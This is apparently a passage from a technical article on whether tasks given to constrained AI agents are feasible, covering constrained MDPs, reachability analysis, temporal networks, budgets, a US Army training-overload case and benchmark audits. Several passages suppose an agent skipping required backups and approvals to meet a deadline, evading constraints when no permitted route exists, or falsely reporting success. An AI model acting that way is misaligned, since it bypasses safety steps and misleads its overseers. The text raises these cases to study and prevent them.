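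Mixing deterministic policies in this way can reproduce everything a randomising agent can do. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the possible occupancy measures are exactly the mixtures of those that deterministic policies produce. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds that, for processes that eventually end, mixtures of finitely many deterministic policies are enough.

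We can prove the 80% version infeasible by scoring every policy as its success rate minus four times its violation rate. The fast route scores 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and the cautious one 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, so no mixture scores above 0.56. A policy that met both requirements would score at least 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Weights like the four used here exist whenever a linear program has no solution, and they serve as an infeasibility certificate.

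### What an average allows in a single run

At q = 0.44 the agent stays within the 5% limit on average over many runs. But in 44% of runs it takes the fast route, and from then on its risk is 10%, twice the limit, so the average offers little protection to anyone affected by those runs.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) closes this gap by requiring the limit to hold again after every possible sequence of events. A low-risk start can no longer make up for a risky finish, and lucky runs can't offset unlucky ones. A 5% limit of this kind excludes the fast route, because the agent would be over the limit as soon as it set out. The best achievable success rate falls to 60%, so the version of the task that requires 75% success becomes infeasible.

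Under this stricter rule, whether a task is feasible can depend on the agent's memory. In an example adapted from Gan and Mandal, half of an agent's jobs come from a customer who accepts no risk and half from a customer who accepts risk. Both kinds of job lead to the same last step, where only a risky action achieves anything. An agent that looks only at the current step must always decline to take that action, because it might be working for the first customer. An agent that remembers which customer the job came from can take the risk for the second customer and complete half the jobs.

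Allowing memory also makes the computation easier, even though the number of possible histories grows very quickly as a task gets longer. Gan and Mandal prove that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, even approximately. With memory, they can compute a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if they allow tiny violations of the limits. Their method carries forward only the reward and the cost that the rest of the run should produce, instead of the whole history.

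Some limits must hold at every moment of every run. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) give the example of a car, which needs enough petrol on each trip, not just on average. They show that a policy that respects a budget on average can overshoot it by any amount in a particular run. Tightening the average budget to compensate may give a needlessly poor policy, or none at all. Their algorithm adds the amount used so far to the state and removes every action that could take the total over the budget. If this leaves no way to complete the run, it returns "Infeasible". The algorithm is fast when the model records the amount each action uses to only a few digits, but with two budgets of this kind, finding any policy that respects both is NP-hard in general.

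### Agents that may not randomise

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues for deterministic policies because they are more predictable. He gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, which would alarm its passengers even if its average risk were acceptable. With only the two routes available, a deterministic agent has to take the same one every time, so the 75% task is infeasible for it.

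Deterministic policies are also much harder to search. With mixtures allowed, the policies form a continuous set that a linear program can search for a solution. Without mixtures, only isolated points remain, and finding a policy that almost meets the limits may not help locate one that does. An agent with 10 actions in each of 20 states has 10^20 deterministic policies even if it ignores the past. For limits on average cost, researchers have known for about 25 years that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Just finding a feasible one is NP-hard with a single limit on the chance of exceeding a budget, or with two limits of most other common kinds.

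McMahan's algorithm partly avoids this difficulty by looking for the lowest cost at which a deterministic policy can achieve a given value, such as a 75% success rate. If that cost is over the limit, the task is infeasible. At each step the algorithm tracks how much value the agent still has to achieve, and it rounds these amounts to limit how many it must consider. It runs in polynomial time, and the resulting policy stays within the cost limit and comes as close as desired to the best value. But if the best policy only just meets the success requirement, the algorithm can miss it because of the rounding.

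The method handles one limit at a time, which can be on the average cost, the total cost in the worst run or the running total. McMahan notes that even an efficient approximation is provably impossible for several limits at once, or for a limit on the chance of exceeding a budget.

### Which constraint to relax

When C and D don't overlap, the person who set the task will want to know how far apart they are. Grontas and colleagues compute the minimal displacement vector, the smallest shift of the constraint set that makes it touch the set of possible policies:

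v = the shortest vector in {d − c : d ∈ D, c ∈ C}

If v is zero, the sets touch. Otherwise, its direction shows which constraints to relax. The algorithm finds v by alternating between improving the policy as if there were no constraints and moving to the nearest point that satisfies them. The two steps settle on the same point if the sets overlap, and otherwise on the closest points of the two sets, with v as the gap between them. In practice, the program reports a task as infeasible when the policy has almost stopped changing but still breaks a constraint. This numerical test depends on the chosen tolerances, so a certificate like the scores above is safer.

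Grontas and colleagues measure the gap between occupancy measures, but the idea is easier to understand with success and violation rates. The table shows three ways to make the 80% version of the two-route task feasible.

| What changes | Required success | Allowed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the success requirement | 75.5% | 5% |
| Only the violation limit | 80% | 6.2% |
| Both, by the smallest total shift | 79.7% | 6.1% |

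Nearly all of the smallest shift in the requirements falls on the violation limit, because allowing one more percentage point of violations raises the success rate by almost four points. This result reflects only the geometry of the trade-off, so it would be a poor guide to policy if a violation meant an injured passer-by. If a limit isn't negotiable, people should hold it fixed and calculate only how far the other requirements have to move.

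The algorithm also returns the policy that comes closest to meeting the constraints, but running that policy can be a mistake. In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went astray. The task was feasible when the allowed (discounted) chance of collision was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, although the robot took a longer path under the stricter limit. At 1 in 50,000 the task was infeasible, and under the closest policy the robot mainly avoided obstacles, heading for the destination only if it happened to end up nearby. When the researchers also required a shorter path, the robot under the closest policy seemed to choose at random between taking an unsafe path to the destination and wandering around a safe part of the grid.

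### Working backwards from the goal

When the probabilities are unknown or even a single violation is unacceptable, reachability analysis identifies the states from which an agent can reach the goal without ever entering a forbidden state.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Stopping takes v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If an obstacle is 35 m ahead, the car will hit it at about 7 m/s after 2.6 seconds of full braking. The car has not yet broken a rule, but it no longer has a permitted policy. A monitor that checks only for violations would not detect the problem until the crash.

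Working backwards finds such states early. A stationary car is safe at any distance from the obstacle. One second before stopping, a braking car is moving at 5 m/s and needs 2.5 m to stop. A second before that, it is moving at 10 m/s and needs 10 m. Continuing back one second at a time, it needs 22.5 m at 15 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s.

For a finite set of states, a program can check feasibility by building a collection that starts with the goal states. It then adds every permitted state that has an action whose possible outcomes are all in the collection, and repeats this until there is nothing more to add. If the starting state is in the collection, the task is feasible, and the actions found along the way form a policy for completing it.

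An agent may also be able to stay out of forbidden states forever without reaching its goal, as a parked car does. The viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can avoid forbidden states forever, whether or not it can complete its task. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which studies systems that switch between modes of operation, first builds a filter that blocks unsafe actions. It then runs the full feasibility check separately, computing the states from which the system can reach its goal in time while avoiding failure.

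Lost states aren't peculiar to vehicles. The payment workflow entered one when Chloe, the only person who could pay, prepared the payment.

### Initially and endlessly feasible states

Many controllers plan only a short way ahead and replan after each step. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of feasibility for a state under such a controller. A state is initially feasible if at least one policy passes the controller's check from that state. It is endlessly feasible if every later state is also initially feasible, whichever passing policy the controller picks at each step.

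Suppose the car's controller checks only that there will be no collision in the next second. At 35 m from the obstacle, the car passes this check because it can travel at most 20 m in that time, but it is already too close to stop. At 50 m it could still stop, but coasting for a second also passes the check and leaves the car 30 m from the obstacle when it needs 40 m to stop. The states at 35 m and 50 m are therefore initially feasible but not endlessly feasible.

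The controller could look further ahead, or it could require the remaining distance to be at least v²/2a at every step. Under the second rule, a car 50 m away can coast for half a second before it must brake. Any state that passes this check leads only to states that also pass, so the two kinds of feasibility coincide.

Yang and colleagues simulated a braking car using controllers with different look-ahead horizons. With a short horizon, some cars crashed from states where they could have stopped, and fewer did with a longer horizon. Another setting was too strict, requiring ten times the necessary braking distance, and so excluded many states from which the car could have stopped. A feasibility check based on that requirement would wrongly reject some tasks that could be completed safely.

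As controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, the set of states they could handle safely started small and grew towards the set that the best possible controller could handle. A half-trained controller can therefore fail on a feasible task. To find out whether a particular agent can do the task safely, people need to compute the set of states it can handle under the policy it actually follows.

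### Allowing for the worst case

The calculation so far assumed that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 4 m/s², and the car would need 50 m to stop. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats such uncertainty as a game between two players. One chooses the agent's actions, while the other tries to cause a failure by choosing everything the agent doesn't control, such as wind, grip or another driver.

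Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain how to turn the yes-or-no question of who wins into a number. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest forbidden state, counted as negative inside the forbidden region. The value V(x) is the smallest g that occurs during the run if both players play as well as they can. In discrete steps, a program starts with V₀ = g and repeats

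Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ g(x), max over actions of the min over disturbances of Vₖ(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. In continuous time this becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. If V(x) is positive, the agent can stay safe, and the action that achieves the maximum shows it how. For the braking car V is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance once that difference is negative, so at 35 m on a dry road it is −5 m. A car 45 m away can stop with 5 m to spare if the road is dry, but if grip may fail its worst-case value is −5 m.

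The second player sees the agent's current action before responding, which makes the analysis deliberately pessimistic. A negative value means the agent can't guarantee safety, but it may still be very likely to succeed. A check that tolerates some risk can use the version in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026), which finds the states from which an agent can reach the target before the forbidden region with probability above a chosen threshold p.

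The standard method calculates V at every point of a grid, and each extra variable multiplies the number of points. Until recently such calculations took minutes to hours, so engineers did them once, before the system went into use. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) reports a solver that takes 9 milliseconds for a three-variable pursuit problem and 16 milliseconds for a four-variable one on a single workstation graphics card. A robot can therefore redo the check as the wind or the obstacles change.

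Their solver handles at most four variables. In the largest case it used 31 grid points per variable, or about a million in all. The same spacing with 13 variables would need more than 10^19 points. Some systems can be split into smaller parts that a program can analyse separately. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results obtained this way for drone models with 6 and 10 variables.

### Learned approximations and their errors

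For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to output V. The best-known method, DeepReach, samples states at random and adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the differential equation at those points. This avoids the grid but leaves small errors almost everywhere. Underestimating V makes a safe state look unsafe and may cause a false stop. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because an unsafe state then looks safe and the agent may start a task it cannot complete safely. DeepReach penalises deviations in both directions equally, so its training does nothing to make overestimates rarer.

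Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, changed the training so that the network is trained to approximate a function slightly below the true value, with the gap set by a safety margin ε. They prove that this target function is never above the true value and is at most ε times the remaining time below it. In a simulation of two aircraft with six variables, DeepReach classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR. But the share of safe states classified as unsafe rose from about 0.3% with DeepReach to 0.65% with ConDR.

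The researchers then used each network as a safety filter, which lets a simple controller run until the network indicates danger and then takes over. They also tested MADR, a variant of DeepReach trained partly on simulated runs. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| System | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables | 17.8 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
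| Two aircraft, 6 variables | 14.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Drone, 13 variables | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

In every aircraft run, one aircraft steered straight at the other from a starting state that an exact solution had shown to be safe. A perfect controller would have avoided every collision, so the failures in those rows come from the learned controllers. The nine- and 13-variable systems have no exact solution to compare with, so some of their runs may have started from states where no controller could have avoided failure.

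ConDR's filter also kept working when the aircraft's real speeds differed from the model's, until the mismatch was about as large as ε. But the proof applies to the exact function, which the trained network only approximates. Guaranteeing the result would require a bound on the network's error at every state. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 points, which supports a bound on 99% of the sampled region with 99.9% confidence, but an agent could still spend its time in the other 1%.

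Other recent work handles much larger problems. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a racing-car filter that takes more than 16,000 sensor values as input, and it transferred to a physical model car and to tracks not used in training.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) focus on the guarantees instead in *From Global to Local*. They first compute a deliberately small safe region with a probabilistic certificate, then recover some of the excluded states while the system is running. In simulated drone races, this increased how often drones reached their goals within the safety constraints. Providing formal guarantees for large systems is still an open problem, according to Yang and colleagues, because the tools that verify neural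 networks also struggle at that scale.

### Realizability

Software agents can also face something like an opponent, such as an approver who is absent. Reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science, tries to build a system automatically from a specification in temporal logic. It separates the facts in the specification that the system controls from those its environment controls. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) describes a game in which the environment sets its facts on each turn and the system responds. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does.

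Consider an agent that must eventually make a payment but must not pay until a manager approves. A planner that treats approval as something the agent can obtain will find a plan in which the agent asks, receives approval and pays. In the game, the manager is part of the environment and can withhold approval forever. The agent must then either pay without approval or never pay. Both violate the specification, so the specification is unrealizable.

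The manager's silence is a counter-strategy. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines a counter-strategy as a strategy for the environment that forces a violation whatever strategy the system follows. It serves the same purpose as an infeasibility certificate and is often more informative, because it shows exactly which behaviour would block the agent. The people who set the task can then judge whether that behaviour is likely. If managers always answer within a day, the task setters can add the assumption that approval eventually comes, which makes the specification realizable. The guarantee then depends on that assumption and lapses if the manager leaves the company.

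Feasibility also depends on whether the agent or its environment moves first. Suppose an agent must freeze an account on the same turn that an alarm sounds, and on no other turn. This is easy if it hears the alarm before acting and impossible if it has to act first. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), which deals with tasks that end after finitely many steps, therefore makes the order part of the problem statement. A feasibility check for a real agent has to use the order in which events will actually happen. If the agent reads a permission setting and acts on it a minute later instead of at once, the setting may have changed.

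For full temporal logic, the time to decide realizability can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Deciding it takes far less computation in GR(1), a restricted language for specifications of the form "if the environment keeps meeting its conditions, the system keeps meeting its own". According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), the GR(1) algorithm needs only a quadratic number of backward steps, similar to those in the braking example, though each step can be slow.

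Language models have recently become good at finding the strategies. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) gave models 1,586 specifications from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. For each, a model had to write either a circuit that satisfied the specification or an environment strategy that proved it unrealizable. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run, then verified the answer or returned a run in which it failed. GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 after at most two rounds of repair. The best conventional tool solved 1,297 in the competition, with an hour for each.

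GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications on its first attempt, both realizable ones and 752 unrealizable ones. It solved only 123 when it answered without reasoning first. The model checker tests answers for both realizable and unrealizable specifications, so a wrong guess can't lead to a wrong verdict about the specification.

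## How deadlines and budgets turn delays into blocks

A safety rule that only slows an agent down can still leave it with no permitted plan. Suppose an AI agent has 480 minutes to migrate 12 database tables to a new server. Migrating each table takes 25 minutes, or 300 minutes for all 12. The agent must also back up each table first, which takes 10 minutes per table and brings the total to 420. The remaining 60 minutes are the slack, the time left after the necessary work and the required safety steps.

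A new rule then requires a person to approve each migration after the backup, and the agent must wait for the answer. The twelve approvals fit into the slack if each takes up to 5 minutes. If each takes 6 minutes, the approvals add 72 minutes, which brings the total to 492 minutes and makes the task infeasible.

No rule forbids any single step, so checking only whether the agent may take each action will not reveal the problem. The agent may not notice it either until late in the job. At 41 minutes a table, the agent finishes the eleventh table after 451 minutes and has 29 minutes left for the twelfth. The migration alone takes 25 minutes, so the agent could still meet the deadline by skipping both the backup and the approval.

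### Feasible on average, late a third of the time

Approval times vary. Suppose each approval takes 2 minutes if the approver is at their desk (probability 0.9) and 30 minutes if they are away (probability 0.1). The average is 4.8 minutes, so the whole task takes 420 + 12 × 4.8 = 477.6 minutes on average. A planner working with averages would call the task feasible, with 2.4 minutes to spare, and the task would also satisfy a limit on average total time.

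But no run takes 477.6 minutes. A run with k slow approvals takes 444 + 28k, which is 444 minutes with none, 472 with one and 500 with two. The agent is late whenever two or more approvals are slow. If the approvals are independent, the probability of that is

1 − 0.9¹² − 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ = 1 − 0.282 − 0.377 = 0.341

or about 34%. If every approval took exactly 4.8 minutes, the average would be the same and the agent would never be late.

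The task is feasible on average, but it is reliably feasible only if a 66% chance of finishing on time is good enough. The table shows how much time the agent would need for better odds.

| Minutes allowed | Slow approvals the agent can absorb | Chance of finishing on time |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 66% |
| 500 | 2 | 89% |
| 528 | 3 | 97% |
| 556 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 780 | 12 | 100% |

The first 20 extra minutes help a lot, but gaining the last 0.4 percentage points takes 224 minutes. Giving the agent less work also helps. With 11 tables and the original 480 minutes, it meets the deadline 91% of the time.

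These figures hold only if the approvals are independent, which they may not be. If the approver is either at their desk all day or away all day, the average total is still 477.6 minutes, but the agent is late in only 10% of runs, by five hours each time.

A run can also become infeasible partway through. After the second slow approval, the agent has no permitted way to finish on time, like the car that was already too close to the obstacle to stop. If only two approvals are slow, it will be 20 minutes late, which is how long two backups take. Skipping those backups would put it back on schedule, and perhaps nobody would notice unless a migration went wrong. So whoever accepts the 66% also needs to decide what the agent should do in the other third of runs.

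### Finding contradictions in a timetable

Adding up the steps is enough when they follow one another and there is a single deadline. Tasks with many steps, and limits on the gaps between them, need a more general test. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, described a model called the simple temporal problem, which planning researchers usually call a simple temporal network. Each event i, such as the end of a backup, happens at some time Xᵢ. Each constraint sets a minimum and a maximum gap between two events:

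a ≤ Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b

The constraint a ≤ Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b is the same as two inequalities, Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b and Xᵢ − Xⱼ ≤ −a. The program draws them as an arrow from i to j labelled b and an arrow from j to i labelled −a. A timetable that meets every constraint exists exactly when there is no loop of arrows whose labels add up to a negative number.

If the labels around a loop have a negative sum, no plan can satisfy all the constraints, because adding the inequalities around the loop cancels the times and leaves the false statement 0 ≤ the sum of the labels. If there is no negative loop, every event has a shortest distance from the starting event, and using these distances as the times satisfies every constraint. The test therefore produces either a plan that works or a negative loop that proves no such plan exists.

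For the database task, the deadline is an arrow from start to finish labelled 480. With 6-minute approvals, the required steps form a path of arrows from finish back to start that adds up to −492. The loop therefore totals 480 − 492 = −12, so the certificate lists the conflicting rules and shows that the task would overrun its deadline by 12 minutes. Without the approvals, the loop totals 480 − 420 = 60, which means 60 minutes of slack.

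The standard algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of events. The database task has about 37 events, so a computer needs a fraction of a second. The algorithm also gives the earliest and latest time for each event. Without approvals, the agent can begin the last table's backup between minutes 385 and 445. If it hasn't begun by minute 445, it can report 35 minutes before the deadline that it will miss it.

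The problem is harder when there is a choice of how to do something. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John goes to work by car in 30 to 40 minutes or by bus in at least 60, and Fred goes by car in 20 to 30 minutes or by carpool in 40 to 50. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20, Fred arrived between 8:00 and 8:10, and John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. John can't have taken the bus if Fred took the carpool, because John would have arrived at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred would have left no earlier than 7:50 and arrived no earlier than 8:30. The other three combinations are consistent with these times.

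Each combination is a simple network that a program can test quickly, but 20 two-way choices make more than a million combinations. Deciding whether any of them works is NP-hard in general. An agent faces such choices whenever it can use either of two tools or do two jobs in either order.

### Durations the agent does not control

The agent decides when to start a backup, but not how long an approval takes. In a simple temporal network with uncertainty, the agent knows the shortest and longest possible durations of such a step, but learns the actual duration only when the step ends. The network is dynamically controllable if the agent has a strategy for timing its own actions that relies only on what has already happened and meets every constraint for all possible durations of the uncertain steps. According to *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling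 with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024), some scheduling methods that don't check for dynamic controllability risk breaking limits on the gaps between tasks once work begins.

Suppose an approval takes between 2 and 30 minutes and expires 5 minutes after the approver gives it. No start time fixed in advance is guaranteed to fall within those 5 minutes. An agent that starts the migration as soon as the approval arrives always complies, so the network is dynamically controllable.

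Now suppose the backup must also be no more than 5 minutes old when the migration starts, and the agent can make only one. If the agent knew the approval would arrive at minute 20, it could start the 10-minute backup at minute 10, but it doesn't know, so it has to guess. If it waits for the approval to start the backup, the approval lapses before the backup is finished. If it starts earlier, the backup may be too old when the approval comes. However long the approval takes, there is a start time that would work, but no strategy is sure to find it. Making approvals valid for 10 minutes solves the problem, because the agent can then wait for the approval, make the backup and migrate at once.

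A check that tested each possible delay separately would have passed the 5-minute version. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) found, unexpectedly, that testing for dynamic controllability itself is tractable. Morris and Muscettola (2005), in *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited*, gave an algorithm whose number of steps depends on the size of the network, not the length of the durations. Testing is much harder when the plan branches, for example if the agent must take different steps when the approver refuses. *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2016) shows that this problem is in the same complexity class as STRIPS planning.

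If steps must run in sequence, guaranteeing a deadline means allowing for the longest possible duration of each. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) includes a proof that the smallest sufficient buffer equals the worst-case overrun. In the database task, the steps take at least 444 minutes and the approvals can add 12 × 28 = 336, which gives the 780 minutes in the table.

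The agent can do far better if it is allowed to work while it waits. It could back up all 12 tables first, requesting each approval as soon as that table's backup is ready. If one person handles the requests in turn and takes 30 minutes for each, the last approval arrives at minute 370, and the agent doesn't need it until minute 395. Waiting for approvals therefore adds no time to the 420-minute job.

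By then the last backup is more than four and a half hours old. If backups must be less than an hour old, the agent can instead back up the next table before it migrates the current one. It then finishes in at most 445 minutes, even if all 12 approvals are slow, so it is certain to meet the same deadline with the same approver. The people who set the task may have a reason to make the agent wait, but they should know that the task will then be late a third of the time.

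Dynamic controllability does not depend on probabilities, so a 30-minute approval counts the same whether it happens one time in ten or one in a million. If an approver might never answer, the wait has no upper limit and no deadline can be guaranteed. Naming a deputy who is sure to answer would restore a limit.

### Budgets as part of the state

Money, energy and tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) can run out, just as time can. Whether an agent can still finish depends on how far it has got and how much it has left. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm for budgets that no run may exceed tracked the amount already used. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) similarly pairs each state with a remaining budget, so the same state can be feasible with one budget and infeasible with a smaller one.

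Some resources can be refilled. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, modelled agents such as electric vehicles, which have to recharge. A consumption Markov decision process adds three things to an ordinary one:

- a capacity, which is the most the agent can hold
- a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a set of reload states, where the agent refills to capacity

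An action in an ordinary state reduces the level from r to r − C(s, a). In a reload state the agent fills up first, so the level becomes the capacity minus C(s, a). The agent fails if the level would drop below zero.

In one of their examples, the capacity is 20 units. An attempt to reach the target from the starting point uses 5 units and has an even chance of success. If it fails, the agent needs 3 more units to return to the starting point and another 2 to reach the charger. It should attempt the target only if it has at least 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 units, and otherwise recharge. It returns from the charger with 19 units, enough for two attempts. By repeating this, it reaches the target with probability 1 without running out.

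A policy that depends only on the agent's location can't do this. If the agent always attempts the target from the starting point, it may run out of energy, and if it always goes to the charger, it never reaches the target. The task is feasible if the agent starts with 2 units of energy, which is enough to reach the charger, but infeasible if it starts with 1.

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for computing each state's minimum starting battery level, which is the smallest level from which the agent can reach its target with probability 1, or infinity if no level is enough. A feasibility check then only has to compare the agent's actual level with this minimum. The method runs in polynomial time, partly because recharging always fills the battery completely. It is faster than copying every state for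 every possible battery level, which would take about a million copies of each state for a battery with a million units.

Reaching the target with probability 1 is weaker than a guarantee, because an opponent who chose the outcome of every attempt could make them all fail. It also puts no limit on how long the agent takes, and it depends on the charger. Without the charger, 20 units are enough for only two attempts, so no policy can succeed more than 75% of the time. Budgets for AI agents often have no equivalent of the charger, since nobody adds to them during the task.

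### Token budgets for language models

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents limits on tokens, tool calls or steps, and told them the total and the amount remaining at every turn. Even with this information, two small open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, struggled to finish tasks within budget. Training them with penalties for exceeding the budget improved their results substantially, including with budget sizes they had not trained on. Larger models may manage budgets better without such training.

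The researchers compared several ways of rewarding the agent. One gave nothing to any run that went over budget, so an agent that was going to fail anyway lost nothing by going over. Another gave −1 to every such run, so failing within the budget scored better than exceeding it. The −1 penalty generally produced the best compliance, although a more gradual penalty more often gave the highest success rate within a particular budget. This fits the earlier model of evasion, in which an agent with no permitted route stays within its constraints only if stopping is worth enough to it.

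In their main test environment, the command that ends the task also uses some of the budget. Stopping safely generally uses budget too, since an agent has to write a report of what blocked it. An agent should therefore stop while it still has enough budget left to stop safely.

The right size for a budget is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that some coding-agent runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task, and that people's ratings of a task's difficulty were only weakly related to its token use. A budget set at the average token use could therefore be at least as unreliable as the 480-minute deadline. *TokenCast* (2026) describes forecasts that a program updates as the agent works, so people could repeat the feasibility check during a run.

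### Several small rules and one budget

The household robot's rules about which room to enter first conflicted only in combination, and the same can happen to rules that draw on one budget. In the database task with backups, 60 minutes of slack remain. Suppose three teams each propose one more safety step:

- an integrity check, at 2.5 minutes a table or 30 minutes in all
- a quick approval, at 2 minutes a table or 24 in all
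- a log entry, at 1 minute a table or 12 in all

Each step uses at most half the slack, and any two fit together, since the largest pair takes 54 minutes. All three take 66 minutes, which makes the task infeasible. No team could have discovered this by testing its own rule alone or with one of the others.

Removing any one of the three rules would solve the problem, although whichever team adds its rule last seems to cause it. The timetable shows that the steps don't all fit, but which one to drop depends on how much each contributes to safety.

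Agents often have several budgets. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an agent that tracks how much of each budget remains and may not take any action that would exceed any of them. This keeps the agent within every budget, but it doesn't ensure that enough remains to finish the task. The method also assumes that doing nothing is always allowed and uses none of any budget, but an agent with a deadline uses up time by doing nothing.

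### Mandatory training in the US Army

In *Stifled Innovation?* (2002), Leonard Wong, a researcher at the US Army War College, did this addition for the Army's company commanders, the junior officers who each lead a company of soldiers. Many levels of headquarters could require their companies to complete training. Wong drew on work by a group of War College students, who collected the requirements from four major commands, three corps and eight divisions and found more than 100.

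Weekends, holidays and similar breaks took up about 109 days of the year, which left 256 for training. The requirements needed about 297, so commanders were 41 days short. The average requirement took less than three days, and the training on the benefits of an honourable discharge took about an hour a year.

About 254 of the 297 days were for training directly related to combat missions. Halving the other 43 days would have saved only about 21 days, and eliminating them would have left commanders with two days to spare, though many people blamed that training for the overload.

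The figure of 297 days is an estimate. Wong assumed a 10-hour day and took the length of each course from an Army research centre and a panel of former battalion commanders. If one exercise could meet several requirements at once, the true total was lower. But his figure of 256 available days was generous, because the Army itself planned on 242. Commanders dealt with the shortage by cutting or shortening training, usually training unrelated to combat, because fewer people would notice.

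Wong and Gerras (2015) found in *Lying to Ourselves* that units rarely had the option of saying they hadn't completed a requirement, so officers often reported training that had not taken place. One captain described squads of nine in which the cleverest soldier took an online course nine times, once in each member's name. Another said his unit had met its quarterly requirement for sexual assault prevention training by gathering soldiers around a radio and telling them, "Don't touch girls." Superiors often knew the reports were inaccurate because they had once written similar ones.

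A 2012 Army Inspector General's report, which Wong and Gerras cite, is further evidence that the load was impossible. It found that companies preparing for deployment couldn't complete all their mandatory tasks at any of the 16 locations inspected. The interviews are weaker evidence of why officers lied. The researchers talked to scores of officers but had no comparison group with a manageable workload. Officers also gave false reports about tasks they could have done but considered pointless, and some lied to protect their soldiers or their careers.

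The Army's experience suggests two things to check when people give tasks to AI agents. The first is whether the requirements add up to an impossible load, which can happen to any agent even when each requirement is reasonable. The second is whether the agent can report that it failed to meet a requirement, because if it can't, people may receive a false report that it succeeded. But the studies can't show whether AI agents would lie, or how often. A language model has no promotion to lose or squad to protect, although its training may have rewarded it for appearing to finish. Experiments that put AI agents under time pressure test this more directly.

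Wong and Gerras recommended that a central authority examine all the requirements together and that senior leaders set priorities among them, instead of leaving each junior officer to decide which ones to ignore. They also wanted leaders to accept an honest report of 85% compliance. One officer had said that a company commander who reported such a figure would seem to be the only one who had failed, because all the others would somehow have reported 100%.

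## Auditing real tasks before agents are given them

The database migration could be checked by adding up minutes because someone had listed every step and how long it took. Few real tasks come with such a list. An agent fixing a bug works among thousands of files on a machine with its own quirks, and whether its fix passes may depend on a test it never sees.

A task audit is a review of actual tasks, tools, permissions and graders to find tasks that nobody can complete as intended. A grader is the program or person that decides whether finished work passes. Most published audits cover benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring how capable AI agents are. Benchmarks are easier to audit than ordinary work because each task usually comes with a known solution and a record of many attempts.

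### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a list of the tools, files, permissions and approvals the task needs. For the database migration, these are read access to the old server, write access to the new one, disk space for 12 backups and an approver who is on duty. The auditor should check each item from the agent's own account, because an administrator's access doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist that includes easily forgotten items, such as exact software versions, files left over from earlier runs, and limits on how often an agent may call a web service. It cites WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where such limits stopped agents from finishing.

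Next, somebody runs a reference solution, which is already known to be correct, under exactly the restrictions the agent will face. If it succeeds, it is a witness plan. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, and found faults in 28 of them, even though the benchmark had already gone through human review and a search for exploits. In 12 of the faulty tasks, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. Rerunning the reference solution detected these changes more reliably than asking AI reviewers. In eight, the machine's limits or set-up interfered with the task. The researchers raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed.

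That margin helps ensure that a permitted plan exists, but an agent has to find the answer that the reference solution starts with. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark timed out at the default limits.

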